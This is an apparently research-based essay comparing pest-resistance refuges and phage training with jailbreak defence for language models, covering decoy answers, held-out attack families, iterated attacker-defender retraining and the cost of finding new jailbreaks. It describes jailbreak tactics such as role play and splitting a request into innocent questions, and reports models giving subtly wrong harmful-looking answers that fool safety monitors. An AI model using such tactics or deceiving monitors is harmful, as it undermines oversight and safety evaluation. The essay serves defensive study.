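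### How a refuge dilutes resistance

The best-studied refuges protect Bt crops, which are cotton, corn and other plants given genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. These genes make the plant produce proteins that kill certain insects by binding to receptors in their gut. A mutation that changes those receptors can make an insect resistant. Farmers have grown Bt crops since 1996, often with ordinary plants nearby as a refuge.

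Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 confers resistance and ten million caterpillars hatch, 10% of them in the refuge. The table shows how many survivors carry two, one or no copies of the resistance gene, if the Bt crop kills every caterpillar on it that lacks two copies and nothing else kills any.

| | Two copies | One copy | No copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch on the Bt crop | 9 | 17,982 | 8,982,009 |
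| Survive on the Bt crop | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Survive in the refuge | 1 | 1,998 | 998,001 |

The nine survivors from the Bt crop become moths among a million others from the refuge, so nearly all of them mate with a moth that has no resistance gene. Their offspring inherit one copy of the gene, and those that hatch on the Bt crop die. Without a refuge, only ten moths would survive. They could mate only with each other, so all their offspring would be resistant.

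If *p* is the share of gene copies that confer resistance and *u* is the share of insects in the refuge, the share in the next generation is

$$p' = p\cdot\frac{u+(1-u)\,p}{u+(1-u)\,p^2}$$

In the example, *p* rises only from 0.001 to 0.001009, and resistance genes take just under 120 generations to make up half of all copies.

### Conditions for a refuge to work

Resistance has to be recessive, meaning that one copy gives no protection, and the high dose is meant to ensure this. *Biotechnology and Solutions* describes a high dose as one that kills at least 95% of the insects with a single copy. Even that may not be enough, because if 5% of them survived in the example, the frequency of resistance would rise by about 45% in the first generation instead of 0.9%.

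Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, simulated recessive resistance and partly dominant resistance (dominance of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1) from the same starting frequency. The table shows, for resistance with no fitness cost, how many generations passed before the resistant version made up more than half of all copies of the gene.

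| Refuge | Recessive resistance | Partly dominant resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 5 |
| 10% | 129 | 7 |
| 20% | 270 | 10 |

Only a very large refuge can partly make up for a dose that is too low. With partly dominant resistance, even a 70% refuge delayed resistance for only 61 generations, a shorter delay than a 5% refuge gave when resistance was recessive. *Impact of violated high‐dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance* concludes that refuges below 20% are unlikely to work well when resistance isn't strictly recessive, and that more than 30% may be needed to stop resistance from spreading.

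Mating also has to be close to random. Survivors are more likely to mate with each other if they mate before meeting moths from the refuge, which is why Sudo and colleagues say the refuge should be near the treated crop. Finally, resistance has to be rare at the start. If one gene copy in ten conferred resistance, 90,000 caterpillars would survive on the Bt crop in the example, and about one moth in eleven would have two copies, so many survivors would find resistant mates.

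Resistance to Bt crops is often incomplete, meaning that resistant insects survive less well on a Bt crop than on an ordinary one. Carrière and Tabashnik found that this delayed resistance more than fitness costs did. With recessive resistance and a 5% refuge, lowering resistant insects' relative survival on the Bt crop from 76% to 43% delayed resistance from 91 generations to 159. Raising the fitness cost from 14% to 30% added only one generation. The jailbreak tax resembles incomplete resistance more than a fitness cost, because it affects attackers only when they need a jailbreak to get past a defence.

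### Thirty years of Bt crops

Early on, modellers warned that pests could become resistant to Bt crops in as little as three years. Some pests did adapt quickly, but many haven't. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) reviews 73 cases, each covering one pest's response to one Bt toxin in one country. In 30 cases the pest hadn't become any less susceptible, and in 17 there were early warnings of resistance but no loss of control in the field. The other 26, up from three in 2005, were cases of practical resistance, where resistance had made the crop less effective. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) updates the total to 80 cases, 30 of them with practical resistance.

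The clearest contrast is between Arizona and India in their control of the pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton seeds. According to *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (2023), most growers in Arizona planted the refuges that regulators required, and more than a quarter of the state's cotton was non-Bt in every year from 1996 to 2005. The moth remained susceptible to Bt. India required a refuge of at least 20%, but farmers largely ignored the rule. Legal planting of Bt cotton began there in 2002, and researchers found resistance in moths collected in 2008. Cotton with two Bt toxins arrived in 2006, and by 2015 resistance to both was widespread.

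India and Arizona differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that refuges caused the difference in resistance. But resistance involves the same genes in both places, which makes a genetic explanation less likely. China provides better evidence because the refuge changed within one region. Non-Bt cotton made up about 13% of the crop in the Yangtze River Valley from 2007 to 2009, and tests from 2008 to 2010 found a small rise in resistance. Farmers then switched to cheaper hybrid seed, about a quarter of which grew into non-Bt plants, and the moth became fully susceptible again. *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019) notes that the farmers created this refuge unknowingly.

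Refuges may help even without a high dose. Tabashnik compares Australia, which combined early Bt cotton with a 70% refuge, with the United States, where the minimum refuge was 4%. The dose was too low for each country's main bollworm. The Australian bollworm stayed susceptible, while the American one was resistant by 2002. The two are different species, so refuge size may not be the only reason their resistance differed.

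### Nothing dilutes a working jailbreak

A refuge has much less effect on organisms that don't mate. Suppose the insects in the example reproduced by copying themselves, and one in 1,000 was resistant. All the resistant ones would survive, along with the 10% of susceptible ones in the refuge. The ratio of resistant to susceptible insects would grow tenfold each generation, and resistant insects would be the majority after about three generations instead of nearly 120. Most of the benefit of a refuge therefore comes from mating, which splits up pairs of resistance genes and leaves offspring that the high dose can kill.

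Even the small remaining benefit depends on susceptible individuals reproducing, but people seldom copy jailbreaks that fail. If an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a well-trained defence, it works just as well no matter how many other prompts exploit an untrained weakness.

Leaving a jailbreak family untrained also creates a wider exposure than planting a refuge does. A 10% refuge exposes roughly 10% of the crop because caterpillars don't choose where they hatch, whereas every attacker can choose to use the weakness the developer left open. Training on other families may also partly close that weakness, so the developer can't be sure it will stay open.

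### Leaving a low-harm weakness open

The strongest case for leaving a weakness open has nothing to do with genetics. Searching for a jailbreak takes time and money, and attackers seem to stop exploring once they have found a way past a fixed model. Suppose a search succeeds with probability *s* and costs *k*, a new jailbreak would be worth *V* to the attacker, and the open weakness already provides something worth *v*. Searching is then worthwhile only if

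$$s\,(V-v) > k$$

Suppose *V* is 100, *s* is 10% and *k* is 8. An attacker with no other option will search, because the expected gain of 10 exceeds *k*. An open weakness worth 30 reduces the expected gain to 7, so the attacker won't search. A weakness worth 5 reduces it only to 9.5, so the attacker still searches.

The main difficulty with refuges is that the weakness left untrained has to be valuable to attackers but do little harm, and these aims conflict for the most dangerous attackers. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon gains nothing from a model that can be talked into writing crude jokes. A weakness that gave them those instructions would allow the harm the developer is trying to prevent.

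The argument works better for everyone else. Many people look for jailbreaks out of curiosity or because the model refuses them something fairly harmless. They may post what they find on public websites, where more dangerous people can copy it. If most of the casual searchers lost interest, there would be fewer jailbreaks to copy. Those who enjoy the challenge might keep looking, since an attack that already works wouldn't challenge them.

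Even then, leaving an attack family untrained is a poor way to satisfy them. A role-play prompt that gets a model to write crude jokes may also get it to explain something dangerous, because the disguise doesn't depend on the topic. To keep the weakness harmless, the model would have to tell the two kinds of request apart. If it can, the developer can let it answer the milder requests when people ask plainly. This gives people the same reason to stop searching for jailbreaks, reduces over-refusal and doesn't teach anyone a jailbreak method.

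Attackers may also have a refuge already. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* describes "natural refuges", which are plants other than the Bt crop that a pest can eat. Less protected models could play a similar role, since an attacker who finds one model difficult can switch to another, such as Grok 4.5, for which universal jailbreaks were easy to find. If easy alternatives reduce attackers' incentive to search for new jailbreaks, the developer of a well-protected model already benefits from them and would gain little by adding a weakness.

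Researchers could test the incentive argument directly by giving two groups of attackers the same model, leaving a mild weakness open for only one group, and counting the serious jailbreaks each group finds.

### Decoys that look like success

A decoy, an answer that looks harmful but is useless, might stop an attacker from searching without revealing anything useful. The closest parallel in farming is a sterile insect, because a resistant insect that mates with it wastes the mating. Arizona stopped requiring refuges in 2006 and began releasing sterile pink bollworm moths, 11.4 billion of them by 2014. Together with Bt cotton and other measures, the releases helped eliminate the pest from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States.

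*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoy system called ProAct. Many attack programs try a prompt, use a judge model to check whether it worked, and revise it if it didn't, so each refusal helps them improve. ProAct replaces the protected model's refusals with harmless answers that look like what the attacker wanted, such as meaningless encoded text. It revises each answer until its own judge mistakes it for a harmful one. If the attacker's judge makes the same mistake, the attack program stops.

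The table shows the attack success rate without and with decoys on 100 harmful requests. DAGR is another program that searches for a single prompt, while X-Teaming plans whole conversations.

| Attack program | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 59% → 1% | 45% → 1% | 2% → 0% |
| TAP | 74% → 16% | 68% → 9% | 2% → 0% |
| DAGR | 94% → 41% | 88% → 33% | 38% → 6% |
| X-Teaming | 99% → 64% | 94% → 28% | 37% → 18% |

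A little arithmetic shows why decoys can help so much. Suppose the model catches a share *d* of attempts, the attacker sees through a share *b* of the decoys, and attempts are independent. The attacker makes another attempt only after seeing through a decoy, so the chance of success within *n* attempts is

$$(1-d)\cdot\frac{1-(db)^n}{1-db}$$

An attacker always recognizes an ordinary refusal, so *b* is 1. If the model catches 90% of attempts, an attacker with 20 tries succeeds 88% of the time. If decoys always fool the attacker, the first caught attempt ends the attack, so the attacker succeeds only 10% of the time. That rises to 18% if the attacker sees through half of the decoys, and to 52% if the attacker sees through 90% of them.

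So the benefit depends mainly on how convincing the decoys are, and the experiment favoured them. The attack programs weren't designed to expect decoys. GPT-4.1-mini was the attackers' model and also wrote and checked the decoys, so the decoys may have been particularly good at fooling it as a judge. The success rates also came from the attack programs' own reports, which are an awkward measure of a defence meant to deceive those programs.

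An attacker who expects decoys can check for them by decoding the text or trying the jailbreak on a question with a known answer. Checking is harder when the answer is a long set of technical instructions, so decoys may work best against people who lack the expertise to spot mistakes, and those people may already be less dangerous.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, tested a more elaborate system that uses four agents to delay, mislead and monitor an attacker over a conversation. They used 100 multi-turn attacks on four older models. The attacks succeeded 6% to 14% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 26% for the best of four other defences. Judge models rated the answers to 53% to 67% of attacks as misleading. Because the test relied on judge models and prepared attacks, it doesn't show that a real attacker would believe the answers or give up. A further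 test of "adaptive" attacks condensed each one into a single carefully written prompt and didn't use attackers who had learned about the decoys.

People may be harder to fool than programs. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a study by the security company Horizon3.ai of traps for hackers, such as a fake file of passwords. Human testers fell for the traps about 37% of the time. The study wasn't about jailbreaking, but it suggests that many people would keep going past a decoy.

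Unlike an open weakness, decoys might also dilute the supply of working jailbreaks. Attackers mostly copy prompts that appear to succeed. If failed prompts also appear to succeed, people may share them, and anyone browsing a public collection would have to sort through more useless ones. This dilution is the closest counterpart to susceptible moths joining the mating population. Neither experiment measured it, and it would last only until people began checking prompts before sharing them.

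ProAct can also harm ordinary users. It acts only when the model refuses, and it didn't lower scores on a test of following instructions. But someone who would have been refused unnecessarily could instead get a convincing false answer, which is worse because they may not realise it is false.

### Holding out families to test a defence

Testing the model is a better reason to leave an attack family out of training than trying to influence attackers. A developer needs to know how well a model will handle attacks that nobody has invented yet, and can only estimate this in advance by testing it on a kind of attack it hasn't seen. Once the model has trained on a family, a good score on that family may show only that it has learned to recognise those attacks.

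*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes often failed on types of attack that weren't in their training data. A test that used only familiar types would not have revealed this.

A developer can hold out a family of attacks for testing without leaving the released model weak to it. For example, the developer can train a test copy on every family except role play, measure how well that copy resists role play, and then train the release version on every family. Repeating this for six families takes six extra training runs. The results describe the training method rather than the exact model people will use, but this way of testing doesn't expose anyone to a known weakness. Leaving an attack untrained to slow attackers down, by contrast, can work only if the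 released model stays vulnerable to that attack.

The held-out family has to differ enough from the others. Holding out TAP while training on PAIR, its close relative, may make the defence look more general than it is. The developer also has to avoid repeatedly adjusting the training method to improve the held-out score, because this would gradually tailor the method to that family. Six families are also a small sample, and the next one may not resemble any of them.

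Decoy answers can make these tests unreliable. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models, without being told to, respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong. These answers fooled every output-only monitor tested, so a model could appear much easier to jailbreak than it was. Training can produce similar behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained to avoid internal signs of harmfulness rarely refused outright, and some of their answers appeared to comply but contained no usable instructions.

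A developer can turn off a separate decoy system during testing, but not a behaviour the model itself has learned. In the study of strategic dishonesty, probes could still detect the dishonesty reliably when checked on questions with verifiable answers.

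## What attackers do after a model is retrained

Retraining a model on known jailbreaks usually stops most of them, but attackers can look for new ones. Whether a training plan slows attackers down depends on how much work it takes to break the retrained model, which most tests of jailbreak defences don't measure. The studies that come closest to measuring it suggest that retraining makes new jailbreaks harder to find but doesn't prevent them.

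### Measuring the cost of a new jailbreak

Imagine an attacker who knows every published method and has a collection of old jailbreaks, but has never tried the retrained model. Let ASR_M(*b*) be the attack success rate this attacker reaches against model *M* after spending a budget *b* on adapting to it. The cost of reaching a chosen success rate *q* is then

$$B_q(M) = \min\{\,b : \text{ASR}_M(b)\ge q\,\}$$

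and the delay that retraining buys is the ratio of *B*_q for the new model to *B*_q for the old one. The budget can be hours, queries or computation. Hours are the natural unit for human experts, queries matter when a company bans suspicious accounts, and computation matters for automated searches. Ehghaghi and colleagues' figures for Tulu 3 are a measure of this kind, with computation as the budget and *q* set at half of the requests.

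An ASR on a fixed set of attacks corresponds to a budget of zero, because the attacker only replays old prompts. Suppose two models both block every prompt in the set, but a newly written prompt gets past the first once in ten tries and past the second once in ten thousand. Both models score 0% on the fixed test, although the second takes a thousand times as many tries to break. Published defences that do well against fixed attacks often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

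### Two rounds of attack and retraining

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which an attacking model and a defending model take turns improving. The defender was RR, an open model that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. GPT-4o extracted the attacker's starting strategies from ten papers on jailbreaking. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, applied them to a pool of 4,000 harmful requests.

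When a prompt failed, the attacker analysed the failure and proposed a new strategy and a new prompt. It made eight proposals per request on the first pass and one on each later pass. It stopped after five passes or once it had succeeded on 95% of the requests. The researchers then trained the attacker on its successes and trained the defender to refuse them. They ran two rounds of this whole process.

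They tested each pairing on 100 requests they hadn't used in training. The attacker had eight tries at each request and needed only one to succeed.

| | Original defender | Defender after first retraining | Defender after second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before training | 55% | not reported | not reported |
| Attacker after round one | 73% | 4% | not reported |
| Attacker after round two | not reported | 9% | 7% |

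The attacker's success rate fell from 73% to 7% over the experiment, but the changes in between are more informative. The first retraining cut the rate from 73% to 4%, which shows how well the defender learned to refuse one particular attacker. The attacker then trained against the new defender and raised the rate to 9%, and this recovery is the more relevant measure. The second retraining lowered the rate only from 9% to 7%. The attacker never trained against the final defender, so a third round of attacks would probably have succeeded more than 7% of the time.

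Training multiplied the attacker's odds of success by about 2.2 against the original defender and 2.4 against the retrained one, though 100 requests are too few to make these figures precise. Retraining the defender greatly lowered the attacker's initial odds but doesn't seem to have reduced the factor by which training improved them.

A published adaptive attack that Wang and colleagues had left out of the retraining loop did better. According to a rule-based judge, it succeeded on every request against the original defender, 96% after the first retraining and 38% after the second. That judge may exaggerate the harm, since a model judge counted most of the attacks on the original defender as failures. None of six known attacks succeeded more than 0.5% of the time after the first retraining, so a developer who tested only those six would have concluded that the first round had nearly solved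 the problem.

The attacker's strength also affects the result. After a round of training, an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model succeeded against the original defender 8% of the time. A reasoning model of the same size succeeded 52% of the time, and one with 14 billion parameters 78%. Any estimate of how long a defence will last therefore goes out of date as attackers get better models.

### What replaced role play

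The kinds of attack that worked changed between the rounds. Role play and fiction fell from about 25% of the successful strategies in the first round, the largest share of any category, to below 5% in the second. The most common categories in the second round were neutral technical language, at about 24%, and indirect or hypothetical questions, at about 22%. One new strategy broke a request into a list of innocent-looking questions in a single message. It resembled a multi-turn attack, although none of the ten papers that the attacker started from described multi-turn attacks.

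These percentages are shares of a much smaller number of successes, so they don't show that technical language became more effective. It may have lost less of its effect than role play did. A hypothetical question can also be hard to tell from a short piece of fiction, so part of the change may come from how the researchers labelled the strategies.

Some of what the attacker learned also worked against a model outside the loop. Wang and colleagues tested each version of the attacker on LAT, another hardened model, and the success rate rose from 39% before training to 57% after the first round and 60% after the second. A developer who retrains a model and forces attackers to improve may therefore make other developers' models slightly easier to attack.

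### Starting again from the original model

In each round, Wang and colleagues went back to the original RR instead of training the previous round's defender further. They trained it on the pooled successful attacks collected so far, along with ordinary conversations to reduce forgetting. Each new version learns all the attack families together, so the order in which they arrive can't make the model forget the earlier ones.

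The order of training still affected which attacks ended up in the archive, because the attacker found its second set of prompts by attacking a defender that could already handle the first. If the developer had started with a different family, the attacker might have discovered different replacements. Wang and colleagues ran only one sequence, so their results can't show how much this matters. They also didn't compare restarting with continued training. *MIXAT* found that attacks prepared in advance, like those in an archive, protect less well than attacks generated during training.

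The defender's average score on 11 tests of general ability hardly changed over the two rounds (56.2% and 56.3%), but its score in school maths fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and its score on one programming test rose from 28.7% to 42.7%. Over-refusal is harder to judge because the researchers put XSTest, the usual test for it, into the training data.

### Training the attacker and defender together

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the pause between attack and retraining. One model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it more deceptive, then answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model scores the exchange, and the scores are used straight away to train the model in both roles. The attacker also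 wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, so refusing everything is a losing strategy.

The idea comes from a simple game in which the judge gives each exchange a score *r* between −1 and 1. Harmful answers score below zero, a plain refusal scores exactly zero, and helpful, safe answers score above zero. The attacker π_A chooses prompts *y*_A to lower the expected score, while the defender π_D chooses answers *y*_D to raise it:

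$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The defender can always score zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt still led to a harmful answer, the attacker could use that prompt every time and push the average below zero. The attacker would therefore gain by changing strategy, so the two could not have been at equilibrium.

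At such an equilibrium, an attacker could not break the model with any budget. But "safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Their tests confirm this. The next table shows attack success rates against three sizes of Qwen2.5 before and after training. PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming, which plans whole conversations, adapted their prompts to the model under attack.

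| Attack | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Training roughly halved PAIR's success rate on two of the models, but an attacker who could use multiple turns still succeeded on most requests. The training used only single prompts, so the multi-turn result may be another case of protection carrying over poorly to an unfamiliar jailbreak family.

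### Attackers diversify when the target moves

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a model that never changed. They took about 250 prompts from the end of each training run and had GPT-4o assign each prompt to one of 35 known tactics. The attacker with the fixed target surrounded the request with detailed context in 86.3% of its prompts. For the attacker that trained alongside its target, each tactic accounted for no more than 29.8% of prompts. Most of its prompts played down the request, added context or only implied the harm, and most of the rest used moral justifications or coded language.

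To summarise this variety in one number, the researchers calculated an effective number of tactics from the share *p*ᵢ of prompts that used each one:

$$N = 2^{H},\qquad H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

*N* would be 5 for an attacker that divided its prompts equally among five tactics and 1 for an attacker that used only one. It was 4.6 for the attacker with a moving target and 1.9 for the one with a fixed target, a ratio of 2.4. The difference was smaller for prompts based on harmless requests. The fixed-target attacker also took the shortcut of changing the intent of some requests, and only about 60% of its rewrites kept the original intent.

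This supports the idea behind leaving a weakness open, which is that attackers stop exploring once they find a method that works. It also shows the drawback of retraining, since attackers have a reason to try other methods each time a developer closes off their favourite.

During training, that variety is useful to the developer, who owns the attacker and can train on everything it finds. Liu and colleagues compared co-training with training on a fixed set of attacks, adding ordinary conversations in both cases. On one large set of disguised requests, the 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 37.2% of the time after co-training and 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. But on a set of popular human-written jailbreaks, the rates were almost identical, at 10.6% and 10.4%. The requests used in training came from the same collection as the disguised requests, which may have contributed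 to co-training's advantage on that set.

After release, variety in attackers' tactics mostly makes the developer's job harder. If nearly all attackers use one tactic, the developer can easily find examples and fix the problem with one round of training. If they use five, the developer has to notice and train against all five, and may see too few examples of the rarer ones. Attackers outside the company also have no reason to share their prompts with it.

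But concentration on one tactic isn't a good sign either, because the attacker with the fixed target stayed with one tactic because it kept working. Developers have to consider the number of tactics together with how often they succeed and how harmful the answers are. In Markasserithodi and colleagues' later rounds, for instance, the attacker got past refusals more often but got less harmful answers. It is a good sign if attackers try many methods and nearly all of them fail, and a bad sign if many of them work.

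### What each side pays

Attackers who need more computation after each round of training might eventually give up, unless the computation the developer needs rises even faster. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared the computation needed by each side in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters against optimised suffixes, making the attacks stronger in later rounds and replaying examples from earlier ones. They then measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate.

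On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lay roughly on straight lines, which corresponds to

$$C_{\text{attack}} = k\,C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

where *C*_defence is the computation spent on adversarial training, *C*_attack is the computation needed to attack one example, and *s* is the slope of the line. The slope was less than 1 for every size of model, so doubling the computation spent on training forced the attacker to spend more, but less than twice as much. If *s* were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs.

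The constant *k* is more encouraging for the developer. Larger models started from a better position, and the lines moved in the defender's favour as the models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. Larger models also needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation.

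A small amount of adversarial training can considerably reduce an attack's success rate at first. In one test, an attack that used a millionth of the computation spent on a model's original training succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The developer does this training once and the protection applies to every user, whereas each attack suffix in the experiment worked on only one example. The developer loses that advantage if attackers find and share a universal jailbreak.

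Attackers can also get around retraining by changing the attack slightly. When Howe and colleagues moved the optimised text from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, training on suffixes gave no model reliable protection. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Robustness to one attack may therefore not carry over to others that a developer would place in the same family.

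Most of these models sorted text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, and weren't chatbots, so the exact slopes probably don't apply to jailbreaks. The general finding that more computation steadily helps both attackers and defenders is more likely to hold.

Newer figures give the attacker's costs in money. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research organisation where most of Howe's co-authors worked, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across the four leading models tested. For the two that withstood every attack, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated minimum is $14,000. These prices can't show how much a dollar of safety training adds to an attacker's costs, because that would require knowing what each developer spent on safety.

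### Jailbreaking deployed systems

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures attackers' effort in hours of expert work. The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took ten minutes in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

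The difference can't be attributed entirely to retraining. The two systems were not successive versions of one model with only the training changed, and companies had added other safeguards in the meantime, such as classifiers that monitor conversations. The tasks also differed. The testers broke the first system with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for the second, so the ten minutes roughly reflects the time needed to copy a jailbreak and the seven hours the time needed to discover one. If someone published the new method, the second system might also take only minutes to break until its developer responded.

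Progress was also uneven. The same system could take far less time to jailbreak for other kinds of harmful request, and basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the differences in robustness to how much work companies put into their defences.

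Even a temporary delay can be valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know that a dangerous capability exists but malicious users can't yet use it cheaply.

How much a delay is worth also depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose attackers take a time *a* to find a working jailbreak and the developer then takes a time *d* to notice and block it, after which the attackers start again. The share of the time that the model is vulnerable is

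$$\frac{d}{a+d}$$

If blocking a jailbreak takes a week, raising *a* from ten minutes to seven hours reduces this share only from 99.9% to 96%. If blocking it takes an hour, the same change reduces the share from 86% to 12.5%. The formula assumes that attackers work without a break and that a fix stops only one jailbreak, so the share should be lower in real systems. But it shows why making jailbreaks harder to find achieves little if the developer takes months to retrain.

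### Keeping up with drift

A separate detector can be adapted to new jailbreaks much faster than a large model can. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data, and it missed more and more jailbreaks over the rest of 2023. They then retrained it every week on new prompts, using its own judgements as labels. With each detector allowed to flag one harmless prompt in a thousand, the one that was never updated missed about 4% of jailbreaks, while the one that labelled its own training data missed 0.3%. Weekly retraining with correct labels did no better than that.

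The method worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually enough for one week's detector to recognise nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks. It could fail badly if attackers switched to something completely new, since the detector would label the new jailbreaks as harmless and then train on those wrong labels. For such cases, Piet and colleagues added a slower check. It takes a suspicious prompt that has produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request inside it with ten others, and tests whether the surrounding text still works as a jailbreak. This check missed more of the familiar jailbreaks but caught some optimised suffixes that the detector had missed.

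The slow drift comes partly from how the researchers built the dataset. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 prompts from the public voting website. They assumed that half of users choose prompts in proportion to each prompt's total votes and half prefer the prompts gaining votes fastest. The drift therefore reflects changes in popularity as well as the invention of new jailbreaks.

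### Viruses trained on evolving bacteria

The closest biological experiment uses phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors can use phages to treat infections, but bacteria quickly become resistant. Here the phage corresponds to the defended model and the bacteria to the attackers. Unlike a pesticide or an antibiotic, a phage can evolve, so researchers can train it in advance by growing it with bacteria that evolve resistance to it.

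In 2021, *Coevolutionary phage training leads to greater bacterial suppression* described such an experiment with phage lambda. After 28 days of co-evolution, the trained phage suppressed bacterial numbers about a thousandfold for three to eight times as long as its untrained ancestor did. Bacteria could become completely resistant to the ancestor with a single mutation, but needed several to resist the trained phage fully. Mutations that gave any resistance to the trained phage were about 100 times rarer, and they did more harm to the bacteria carrying them. A developer would want this kind of result from adversarial fine-tuning, because it measures how long new attackers take to get around the defence.

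Borin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of bacterial suppression by phage cocktails*, then compared a trained phage with a mixture of two specialist phages. Lambda enters a cell by attaching to surface proteins called receptors. The specialists each used a different receptor, while the trained phage could use both. An earlier version of the trained phage, with only eight days of co-evolution, could also use both receptors but did no better than the mixture. The fully trained version suppressed the bacteria significantly better than the mixture for 15 days and eliminated them in three of five flasks.

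The difference came from a weakness that the two specialists shared. Both needed the same transport protein inside the cell to get their DNA in. Mutations affecting that protein protected the bacteria against both, so covering two receptors was not enough. The trained phage had evolved a way around this defence. The extra 20 days of co-evolution helped because they exposed the phage to the resistance that the bacteria evolved next.

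Training a model on several known jailbreak families could likewise leave a weakness that none of them covers, and an attacker who adapts to the training is more likely to reveal it than a fixed set of prompts. Phage researchers have made a similar comparison between co-evolution, in which the bacteria evolve too, and training in which only the phage evolves. *Evolutionary and co-evolutionary phage training approaches enhance bacterial suppression* (Ngiam, Weynberg and Guo, 2024) notes that others had reported success with both. A later review, *Phage and endolysin-based inhibition of Klebsiella pneumoniae*, concludes that bacteria end up less resistant when researchers train the phage by co-evolution.

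Bacteria eventually escape even well-trained phages, and a phage trained on one patient's bacteria may not work on another's (Lahoud, Labador and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Evolutionary Steering and Coevolutionary Phage Training to Generate Predictable Phage-Antibiotic Synergy*). According to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, some phage–bacteria pairs never enter an arms race, because the bacteria quickly develop resistance that the phage can't overcome. A hundredfold drop in the number of successful variants should also delay attackers less than it delays bacteria, because attackers search deliberately.

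Bacteria that become resistant to a trained phage can also become more sensitive to some antibiotics. Lahoud and colleagues tested five strains resistant to trained lambda and found that all were more sensitive to erythromycin and rifampicin, while a strain resistant only to the untrained phage was not. These five strains all had mutations in a gene that helps build the cell's outer layer, which normally keeps out large, water-repelling molecules. The researchers correctly predicted from this that two other large, water-repelling antibiotics would also work better.

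A similar effect would help layered safeguards. Jailbreaks that get past a co-trained model might have to be longer, stranger or more indirect than the ones they replace, which could make them easier for a separate classifier to catch. Or they might be subtler and harder to catch. Researchers could test this by running the successful attacks from each round of co-training through a classifier that was not part of the training.
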